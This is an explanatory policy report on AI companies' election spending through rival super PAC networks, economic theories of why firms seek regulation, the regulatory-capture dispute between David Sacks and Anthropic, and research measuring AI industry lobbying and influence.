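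Meta used company money and concentrated on the states. It announced $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a super PAC in California, but it may have spent much less. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker, put the spending of Meta's groups at $1.9 million by about mid-2026, all of it in Texas and Illinois, and listed the two large funds as dormant.

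Google's parent, Alphabet, has a more conventional corporate committee that gives to federal candidates in both parties.

### Why the totals disagree

The table compares the networks' announced totals with the independent expenditures in their election filings. An independent expenditure is spending on a message that urges people to vote for or against a candidate, made without coordinating with any campaign. The fundraising claims come from Axios, including its *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the spending totals from NDTV Profit, and the filings data from Citation Needed.

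| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money the group said it had raised | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by the end of June |
| Total spending on the elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Independent expenditures in filings | $37.3 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races, to late October |

The filings show about $61 million of independent expenditures by the two networks, close to The Intercept's count and roughly half of the $117 million in the spending totals. The rest probably includes issue ads by the nonprofits, running costs and money passed to other groups. For example, Public First Action gave $2 million to the Latino Victory Fund, which reported the resulting ads as its own.

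Figures for spending in support of Graham vary. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that American Mission spent over $2 million. Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* put spending by all pro-AI groups at $4.5 million. The tracker's $5.2 million also includes spending by Building the Future, a group that supports candidates who favour data centres and was a late addition to Leading the Future's network.

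Leading the Future's fundraising claims seem to have included promised donations. The group said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in that year's filings. The Brockmans' missing $25 million may explain part of the difference, and gifts to Build American AI might explain more.

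Public First Action announced at the end of June that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic had given $20 million by then and gave another $20 million in July, which should bring the total to at least $100 million and Anthropic's share to about 40%. If the group's figure is right, other donors gave at least $60 million, and the public doesn't know who most of them are. Scripps News reported in September that half of the $80 million had come from Anthropic, but this counts the July gift in Anthropic's share and not in the total.

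### How each side defends the spending

Leading the Future says it wants regulation, but at the national level. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Reuters that the group looks for "champions" who will advance a strong national framework. After the election, he argued that no AI law can pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about regulation needs a broad coalition. Brockman has written that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

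The group's choices give this some support. It backed Jay Obernolte, who went on to introduce the FRONTIER Act, which includes a power to suspend dangerous models. But the bill would also preempt state laws, which is what Leading the Future wants most. The only candidate it spent money to defeat had written a state safety law, and several of those it supported campaigned against "heavy-handed" rules.

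Carson defends Public First by arguing that its supporters had to respond to Leading the Future. He promises that "no elected official will stand alone" when they back AI safeguards. His argument is fairly strong, because if only one side spends money, legislators will learn that regulating AI endangers their careers, whatever voters think of it.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated in April that the nonprofit Public First Action had already passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. The group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who openly gave $500,000 to Public First PAC, said using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard".

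Spending in Colorado was even more secretive. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* reports that neither group disclosed the $2 million gift to the Latino Victory Fund before Rutinel won his primary. The fund spent the same amount on ads supporting him and opposing his opponent. The ads Transformer examined were about immigration, drug prices and voting rights. Public First said the fund had chosen the ads itself. The arrangement was legal, but voters could not have known that a group concerned with AI had supplied the money.

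Leading the Future has not been fully open either. Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. Perplexity, an AI company with government contracts, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a separate entity.

Transformer accepts that hiding a donor's name is much less dangerous than hiding what an AI model can do. But voters seem to want to know who the donors are. In a Data for Progress survey of more than 3,000 likely voters, described by Arab48, about three-quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to vote for a candidate. Public First's named donors are mostly people who work on AI or its safety. If the unnamed donors are similar, naming them would have lost the group's candidates some votes but spared the group a charge of hypocrisy. Voters would have had even more reason to know about donors from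 other backgrounds.

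## Why would a company ask to be regulated?

Companies usually lobby against rules that would bind them. Economists have studied the exceptions for decades, and most of their explanations are unflattering: a regulation can keep out newcomers, burden rivals or take the place of a harsher law. But a company may also want a rule because it would lose business to less careful competitors if it took precautions alone.

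### Regulation as a benefit to the industry

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler made the classic argument that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He thought an industry could get four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in any new major carriers since 1938, and butter producers wanted the state to suppress margarine.

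Voters put up with this because each airline gains a lot from keeping out a competitor, while each passenger loses only a little and has no reason to organise. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the same reasoning to technology and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather leave most new technology to general law, such as the right to sue for harm.

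Stigler accepted that some regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, hurts the industry it covers, but he considered such cases exceptional. His theory works best when an industry agrees on what it wants, and AI companies disagree. Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz have resisted much of what Anthropic asks for. If the theory applies here, one part of the industry is seeking regulation that would help it and hurt another part.

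### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how a company's push for regulation could win public support. Baptists in the American South wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the laws because legal shops had to close for the day. The Baptists supplied the moral argument, and politicians could please both groups by repeating it.

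The two groups care about different parts of a law. In 1977, for instance, Congress in effect required new coal power plants to install equipment that removes sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists got cleaner air, and eastern mining companies, whose coal was high in sulphur, got protection from cleaner western coal.

Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. The comparison is a little awkward because the bootleggers did not believe alcohol was sinful, whereas the head of an AI company may both fear the technology and profit from restricting it. Yandle's idea is still useful for reading a bill, because the danger of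 AI does not explain a provision that helps the company that proposed it but does nothing for safety.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit even from a rule that raises its own costs, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in their 1983 paper *Raising Rivals' Costs*. When a rule makes production more expensive for a large firm's competitors, the market price tends to rise. The large firm gains if the price at which it can sell its usual output rises by more than its own average cost. For example, if a rule raises the price by $2 per unit and the firm's cost by $1, the firm earns an extra $1 on every unit. Unlike in a price war, it does not have to lose money first or drive anyone out of business.

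AI safety rules work slightly differently because much of the cost is fixed. Writing a safety framework or hiring an auditor may cost about the same no matter how many customers a developer has. The table uses invented numbers for two AI companies that each make a 10% profit before a new rule and must then spend $10 million a year to comply.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
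| Profit before the rule | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Result if the rule covers everyone | $990 million profit | $5 million loss |
| Result if the rule exempts small firms | $990 million profit | $5 million profit |

Without an exemption, the burden on the small firm is 200 times heavier relative to its revenue. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that a larger company like Facebook has the resources to follow more rules, while a small one just getting started might find it harder (quoted in Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!*, 2026).

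The large firm does not necessarily come out ahead, though. If the small firm closes and half its business moves to the large one, the large firm gains $25 million in revenue and $2.5 million in profit, but it spends $10 million on compliance. Four such firms would have to close before it broke even. A fixed cost is therefore a poor way to get rid of one small competitor. It is more useful for keeping out many of them, or one that would have become very large.

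### What a size threshold changes

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would exempt any company with AI revenue below $500 million a year and AI research spending below $1 billion. The small firm in the example would be exempt unless it spent at least $1 billion on AI research. The large firm would still pay $10 million, so the rule would slightly favour its small competitor.

If Congress required approval only for models above a certain size, companies below that threshold would be exempt. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush small start-ups with paperwork. Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that large companies can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits and start-ups cannot. It predicts that Anthropic would clear such a threshold and start-ups would not, but in that case the start-ups would not need approval.

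The exemption is less help to companies that are becoming serious competitors. In the example, a firm with AI revenue of $499 million would pay nothing, while one with $501 million would pay about 2% of its revenue, twenty times the large firm's share. A newcomer with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $1.2 billion would pay the full 20%. It could probably afford this, because $10 million is less than 1% of its research budget, but investors might notice the expense.

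Thresholds also become outdated as the frontier advances. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, makes this complaint about the bill Anthropic drafted. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He later said the 10^25-operation threshold was about one-hundredth of the computing used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

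Sacks is right that 10^25 operations no longer marks the frontier. But the June framework also requires a company to meet one of the financial tests, and cheaper computing alone would not give a start-up $500 million in revenue. If the bill kept those tests, his prediction would take much longer to come true, though he would have a strong case if it dropped them.

A threshold that exempts small firms, wherever it is set, does not address the complaint that the companies above it write the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules aimed only at frontier laboratories let the incumbents write them and then keep competitors out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Exempting small firms also does not stop the large ones from choosing weak rules for themselves.

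### The meatpackers

The American meat industry is a well-known example of big business accepting regulation. In the 1880s, refrigerated rail cars allowed a few Chicago companies to ship beef across the country and undersell local slaughterhouses. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust*, a 1992 article by the economist Gary Libecap, describes how local firms fought back, partly by claiming that the refrigerated beef was diseased, which threatened sales at home and abroad. Congress passed a federal inspection law in 1891, and a government stamp could reassure customers who would not have trusted a packer's own promises.

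The historian Gabriel Kolko put more weight on competition. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), he called the big meatpackers "warm friends of regulation", especially when it mainly affected their small competitors. In 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* caused a scandal over conditions in Chicago plants, the packers accepted stricter inspection but fought over its terms. They wanted taxpayers to pay for it, objected to putting dates on cans, and sought the right to challenge inspectors in court. They won on funding and dates.

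A weakness in Kolko's explanation is that the 1906 law covered only meat sold across state lines or abroad, so it didn't apply to the many small slaughterhouses that sold locally.

AI developers could benefit from reassuring customers in much the same way. A bank or hospital may be more willing to buy a model that has passed a credible official test, and an accident at one developer could damage trust in all of them. But meat inspectors could recognise a diseased carcass fairly reliably, and nobody has an equally good test for a dangerous AI model, so official approval might reassure customers without making them much safer.

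### Avoiding something worse

A company that dislikes all regulation may still support a mild law to head off a harsh one. Suppose a harsh law would cost it $100 million a year and has a 30% chance of passing. On average, the company expects to lose $30 million a year. If a mild law costing $10 million a year would remove that risk, the company is better off with it, as long as the harsh law's chance of passing is above 10%.

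John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found some evidence of this kind of behaviour in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a study of American pollution published in 2000. Emissions of toxic chemicals fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. They suggested that companies cleaned up voluntarily where they had more reason to fear a strict law. If so, a voluntary promise is partly a response to that threat, though the public may still benefit from it.

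Companies may also ask for a federal law because states are passing their own. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued in 1985 that carmakers came to accept federal pollution rules in the 1960s because they feared stricter and conflicting state ones. A single federal rule saves a company from having to comply with different rules in different states. It can also replace the strictest state rule with a weaker one, so it is hard to tell from a request for uniformity whether the company wants simpler compliance or weaker regulation.

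Protection from lawsuits is another possible motive. A 2% yearly chance of a $1 billion court judgment costs a company $20 million a year on average, twice the compliance bill in the earlier example. Ball proposes an explicit trade, in which developers who opt into oversight by government-authorised private bodies would be immune from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A company could sensibly accept quite demanding supervision on those terms.

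Anthropic says it does not want this trade, and its proposals would leave existing liability in place. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei adds that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. This makes protection from lawsuits a weaker explanation for Anthropic's position, but still a possible one, because a developer that had passed an official audit could show the result to a court as evidence of reasonable care. That evidence would be less useful if developers had to pay for harm however careful they had been, but Amodei does not propose that.

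### A rule that binds everyone

Developers say they ask for regulation because none of them can safely slow down alone. The next table presents this argument in terms of game theory, with two firms that each choose whether to develop AI carefully or race. The invented scores combine each firm's profit with the value it puts on avoiding a catastrophe, and higher is better.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B races |
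|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Firm A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B is careful (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both firms race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both were careful.

Now suppose a law takes 2 points from any firm that races. Racing then earns a firm 2 points if the other is careful and 0 if the other races, while being careful still earns 3 or 1. Both firms now do better by being careful, so each has reason to support a law that would punish it for racing. The law works only if the firms expect the regulator to enforce it. If the regulator caught half of all violations, the average penalty would be 1 point, and each firm would be indifferent between racing and being careful.

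Amodei thinks companies can also change these incentives without a law. In his November essay, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices attracted them to Anthropic. He says the companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. This could give companies more reason to be careful, but he still thinks the industry needs regulation.

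The two-firm example leaves out competitors that the law cannot reach. Amodei estimates that the leading American laboratories are usually only six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so they could lose their lead under a strict American law if China did not slow down too. The example also leaves out differences between the firms. A law that slowed everyone at the same rate would help keep a leader such as Anthropic in front.

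### Sacks's accusation

Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for more than a year. On a podcast in May 2025, he accepted that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries, but said Anthropic was hyping them without evidence and had "an agenda". That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened start-ups. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article strongly sympathetic to him, recounts both remarks.

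Sacks makes two separate claims, that Anthropic exaggerates the danger and that the rules it wants would benefit it. Later events have weakened the first claim, notably the vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found and the break-in at Hugging Face. Sacks himself now warns AI companies that they would face lawsuits if their models enabled a very damaging cyberattack.

On the second claim, Anthropic points to the exemptions for smaller developers in the laws it has supported. Amodei added in an October 2025 statement that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that harming them would make no sense for the company. That argument is persuasive for start-ups that build products on Claude, but less so for the few that might train a competing model.

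Sacks also rejects the argument that the companies need a law to slow down. On 13 September 2026, after Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace, he told them in a post to go ahead (reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). He argued that their two companies already dominate the frontier and need nobody's permission, and that slowing down would be good business because the market punishes unreliable models and the courts punish harmful ones. If they demanded their preferred regulations first, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

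In the table's terms, Sacks thinks being careful already brings the higher score. Anthropic has since delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, so a company can slow down somewhat without a law. But Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, which does not suggest that Anthropic's competitors feel the same pressure. Sacks's advice is also hard to carry out. He tells Anthropic and OpenAI to agree not to build superintelligence, but in the same post he objects to the antitrust exemption they might need for such an agreement, which he says would let them "form a cartel".

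Sacks's complaint about Anthropic's conduct in Washington is stronger. When Amodei published his second essay on pacing, Sacks asked whether Amodei knew what Anthropic's lobbyists had been pushing for. Safety advocates had asked much the same question about the October draft. They thought the draft was too weak and Sacks thought it covered too many companies, and both criticisms could be right.

### The dispute over a self-regulatory body

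One of Sacks's main targets is a proposal to supervise AI the way the United States supervises stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers. The brokers pay for it, and a federal agency oversees it. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a similar body for AI, which would test frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that within a week the Trump administration was considering such an independent regulator.

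Sacks attacked the idea in August. He called the word "self-regulatory" a "fig leaf" for a new agency that would report to the government and approve models before release. He said models would wait for approval the way people wait at the Department of Motor Vehicles, while China caught up. He also said Hassabis and Amodei were behind the plan, and that it would become "pure regulatory capture".

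The fear of delay is reasonable, but delay would not necessarily help the leading developers. They release frontier models more often than anyone else, so they would spend the most time waiting for approval. But they would gain if they could keep selling their existing models while a newcomer waited, much as established airlines gained when the Civil Aeronautics Board turned away new carriers. Whether the body would favour incumbents therefore depends on its deadlines, how it treats models already on the market, and who writes the tests.

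The secret tests in Hassabis's plan would deal with part of this problem. Amodei's position differs somewhat from the one Sacks attributes to him. His June essay proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing. Amodei also asks for safeguards against political favouritism, and has since written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

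A draft executive order to create the self-regulatory body circulated inside the administration but made little progress, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The administration turned instead to September's voluntary accord. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that protect them from competition, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He has also opened an investigation into several leading AI companies.

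On 3 December, the six companies that had signed the accord met administration officials again. They agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes the White House statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). These standards may well improve safety, but the companies will apply them to themselves. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Mother Jones in July that companies were unlikely to fix the problems without strong interventions that changed their incentives.

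Sacks objects to self-regulation because he fears it would be a government agency in disguise, while other critics fear that the industry would be too lenient with itself.

### Export controls and open-weight models

Anthropic's critics also say that its views on chips and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, suit its business. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) argues that the company depends on keeping its models closed and expensive, and that open-weight models let start-ups avoid paying it. He accuses Anthropic of casting suspicion on those models while pressing for limits on chip exports to China.

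The economic argument is sound but incomplete. Chinese companies release many of the best open-weight models, and American businesses can use them instead of buying access to Claude or ChatGPT. If Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, their models will probably improve more slowly. Chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China may also become available to American developers, perhaps at a lower price.

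Amodei gives a different reason for the controls. He expects powerful AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and thinks even a three-year lead could be decisive in a war, so he wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to their adversaries. Many people with no stake in Anthropic also favour the controls. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026, members of both parties in Congress pushed for stricter ones in the year-end defence bill. But we cannot infer from their support how much Anthropic's interests influence its own view.

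Rules on open-weight models raise a harder problem, because a rule that treats every developer equally can still be much more difficult for some to follow. Amodei's June essay has no separate rule for open-weight models, but he wants the government to have the power to reverse the release of dangerous models. A closed developer can withdraw a model by switching off access, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Ball notes that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor how people use them, and cannot guarantee that the safeguards will stay in place, since users can often remove them cheaply. A company like Meta could not solve these problems just by spending more on compliance.

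The same facts also support stricter treatment on safety grounds. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, releasing it permanently and without reliable safeguards would be more dangerous than selling access to it. A sensible rule might then burden open developers more, even if closed developers had no part in writing it. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change. A restriction only on models with demonstrated dangerous abilities would be easier to defend than one on all open-weight models.

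### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What the company should favour | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Control over entry | Licences or approvals that newcomers need and existing products do not | It supports easy entry for new frontier developers |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | Safety rules with unnecessary details that help the company | It keeps supporting a rule after those details disappear |
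| Raising rivals' costs | Requirements it already meets and competitors do not | It supports rules that cost it more than its competitors |
| Forestalling a harsher rule | A mild proposal when a strict one seems likely, and less interest once the threat fades | It asks for strict rules when no law is in prospect |
| Uniformity | One federal rule, even a strict one | It supports different state laws after a federal law exists |
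| Protection from liability | Legal immunity in return for compliance | It accepts full liability as well as regulation |
| Collective action | Strict, enforceable rules that bind every competitor and itself | It resists enforcement or seeks exemptions for itself |

A company that wants to burden its rivals and one that wants to escape a race will both ask for rules that cover the whole industry. But the company that wants to escape the race should want stronger enforcement, because a law that nobody enforces does not stop the race. Anthropic's October draft makes it difficult to halt a model, which fits poorly with the collective action explanation unless fear of political abuse accounts for it. Anthropic's support for the stricter Massachusetts proposal fits much better.

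The timing of a company's request can also mislead readers about its motives. Amodei asked for tougher federal rules at the end of November, shortly after an election had made strict legislation more likely. A company trying to head off even stricter laws might have done the same. But AI systems had also become more dangerous that year, so a company that was just more worried about the risks would have asked for tougher rules too. What Anthropic asks for if Congress loses interest in regulating AI would be better evidence.

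## What have studies of AI companies' political influence measured?

Researchers have counted AI lobbyists, coded news coverage and analysed companies' comments to regulators. They have learned a fair amount about how companies try to influence policy, but much less about whether the companies succeed. None of the main studies compares companies that warn about AI risks with those that do not.

### What would count as proof

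The Harvard scholars Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people allege capture much more often than they prove it. They think anyone who makes the charge should provide three things:

1. An account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to challenge.
2. A change in policy away from that public interest and towards the industry's interest.
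3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the change.

A company's motive for influencing a rule is a reason to suspect regulatory capture, but it doesn't prove it. Nor does the fact that the company gained from the rule. Almost every rule helps some firms more than others, so a researcher who looks for winners will nearly always find some. Carpenter and Moss reject Stigler's recommendation to work out a law's purpose from its effects.

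They think the strongest case is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board's exclusion of new airlines. Even in that case, they doubt that anyone has proved how much the airlines' own actions caused the policy.

Capture also varies in degree. In what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. If lobbyists got the audit requirement removed from an AI law that still required useful disclosures, that would be weak capture at most.

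Industry can also use its influence to weaken or remove rules, which is called corrosive capture. One method is preemption, as when federal banking agencies stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks in the 1990s and early 2000s. Sacks's fear of rules that keep out competitors and safety advocates' fear of a weak preemptive law are both predictions of capture, and both would need the same kind of proof.

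### Capture in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to funding academic research. Two members of the team read each of 100 news articles and noted the mechanisms in it. The final count was 249 instances.

The team drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, which covered the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

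The results depended heavily on which articles were studied. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. A high rate is to be expected in the forum collection, which consisted of articles about regulation and capture. The Reuters figure is no better as an estimate of how often companies lobby, because most lobbying is never reported in the news.

The two readers of each article often disagreed at first. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. Exact matches are hard to get with 27 mechanisms to choose from, so having only 21 is less worrying than it looks. The 35 articles with no overlap are a bigger problem, because they suggest that another team could read the same articles and reach quite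 a different total.

Some of the mechanisms also don't fit the word "capture" well. Breaking copyright or privacy law counts as one, although a company can break a law without changing it. Lobbying counts whatever the company asks for, so Anthropic's support for a stricter law would count the same as Meta's opposition to one.

Birhane and colleagues say that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results cannot show whether any mechanism affected regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which may be right but cannot be established by the count of 249.

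### Evidence in public comments

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 2010 that well-resourced participants can gain an advantage in agency rulemaking by sending officials large amounts of technical information. She called this information capture. Rulemaking on AI seems especially vulnerable to it, because developers know more about their models than officials do.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this idea on 40 federal dockets, the public files in which agencies collect comments. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short ones, near-copies from mass campaigns and some others. They used language models to find the sources these comments cited, about 26,500 citations, and compared different types of commenter at equal comment length.

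Businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of organisation, though more than individuals did. The researchers' model predicts about four citations in a business comment of typical length, about seven in one from a trade association, and more than nine in one from a university or civil society group. Businesses also cited websites about six times as often as research articles.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of Wagner's idea, in which companies overwhelm officials with studies. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea, because comparing comments of equal length does not show who supplied the most material in total. Longer comments contain more citations, and in the researchers' model a business comment twice as long as a university's would contain about as many. Businesses also sent more comments than any other group.

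A count of citations also misses what may be a developer's main advantage, its unpublished knowledge. If OpenAI describes an internal test of a new model in a comment to officials, it gives them technical information that outsiders cannot easily check, but the comment may cite no sources.

The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight organisations, including 10 businesses and 13 civil society groups, made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 49% for civil society groups.

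Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" because the groups draw on many kinds of source and so leave officials with more options. That description seems generous, because a group can cite varied sources that all support the same conclusion, and the researchers did not record which policies the comments favoured.

They also did not measure whether the comments changed anything. They mention Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Legislatures have produced most of the AI laws that developers have fought over, so comments to agencies are only a small part of the companies' influence.

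### What experts thought in early 2024

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied the less public kinds of influence by interviewing people who had seen them. They held 17 interviews that January and February with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

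Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, and influence through universities came up in 10. Only one expert mentioned companies overloading officials with information, which fits what Tran and colleagues later found.

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules that would keep out competitors. Only three discussed effects on competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

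These interviews are now mainly of historical interest because they took place before the dispute over SB 1047 and the creation of the AI super PACs. The group of experts was also small, and the researchers chose it partly for convenience. They showed the experts a list of methods of influence before asking which ones mattered, which may have affected the answers.

Some of the experts were concerned that voluntary practices such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would set the agenda for regulation. That concern has held up well, since California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish safety frameworks.

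### Counting lobbyists

In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, had reported working on at least one of these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. When they counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client separately, companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings.

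The figure of 3,570 includes anyone who listed one of these subjects even once during the year, and most of these lobbyists worked on many other issues. Many of the clients were not AI companies. Walmart and the American Hospital Association each had 28 such lobbyists, as many as Nvidia. Tanglis and O'Grady point out, however, that the search missed people who worked on data centres but described the subject as "energy infrastructure".

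They argue that the growth in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. Congress did pass very little while the number of lobbyists rose. But companies also hire lobbyists when they expect a law that will affect them, so the number would probably have risen even if Congress had been about to regulate. The count is consistent with both explanations and does not include what the lobbyists asked for.

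### Can safety claims weaken oversight?

Some scholars suspect that a company's work on safety can help it avoid stricter rules. According to Tran and colleagues, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, a developer might persuade officials that its own tests are thorough enough to make government inspections unnecessary.

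OpenAI's 2025 letter about SB 53 fits this argument because it proposed a voluntary testing agreement as a way to comply, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for compulsory audits in Illinois fits it badly. The argument therefore describes something companies have sometimes done, but it does not show how often they do it.

Deepak P. (2024) makes a related criticism in *AI Safety*. He thinks talk of safety has already pushed some regulation in undesirable directions and may give exploitative or harmful AI a "veneer of safety". This too is an argument about what could happen, and he does not measure how common it is.

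### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A more specific accusation is that developers warn about extinction to draw attention away from the harm their products already do. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and he argues that AI companies have found a new method, which is to talk about much larger future dangers.

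Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. That March, Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. In September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks they more likely noticed how well the message worked and kept using it.

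The timing does not show that one concern displaced the other, though it is suggestive. OpenAI was already lobbying for lighter treatment under the Act in 2022, before the public warnings of 2023. The final Act covers both present uses, such as screening job applicants, and the most capable general-purpose models. If the companies hoped that talk of catastrophe would spare them regulation, they had little success. The same concern motivated SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, all of which target frontier developers.

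One reply to the accusation is that governments can deal with more than one danger, and some rules help with several. Whistleblower protection, for instance, is useful whether an employee has discovered a discriminatory product or a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Tanglis and O'Grady themselves mention the extinction statement near the start of their report and use it to support a call for regulation that would also protect workers and children.

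The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the accusation that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's immediate harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe did.

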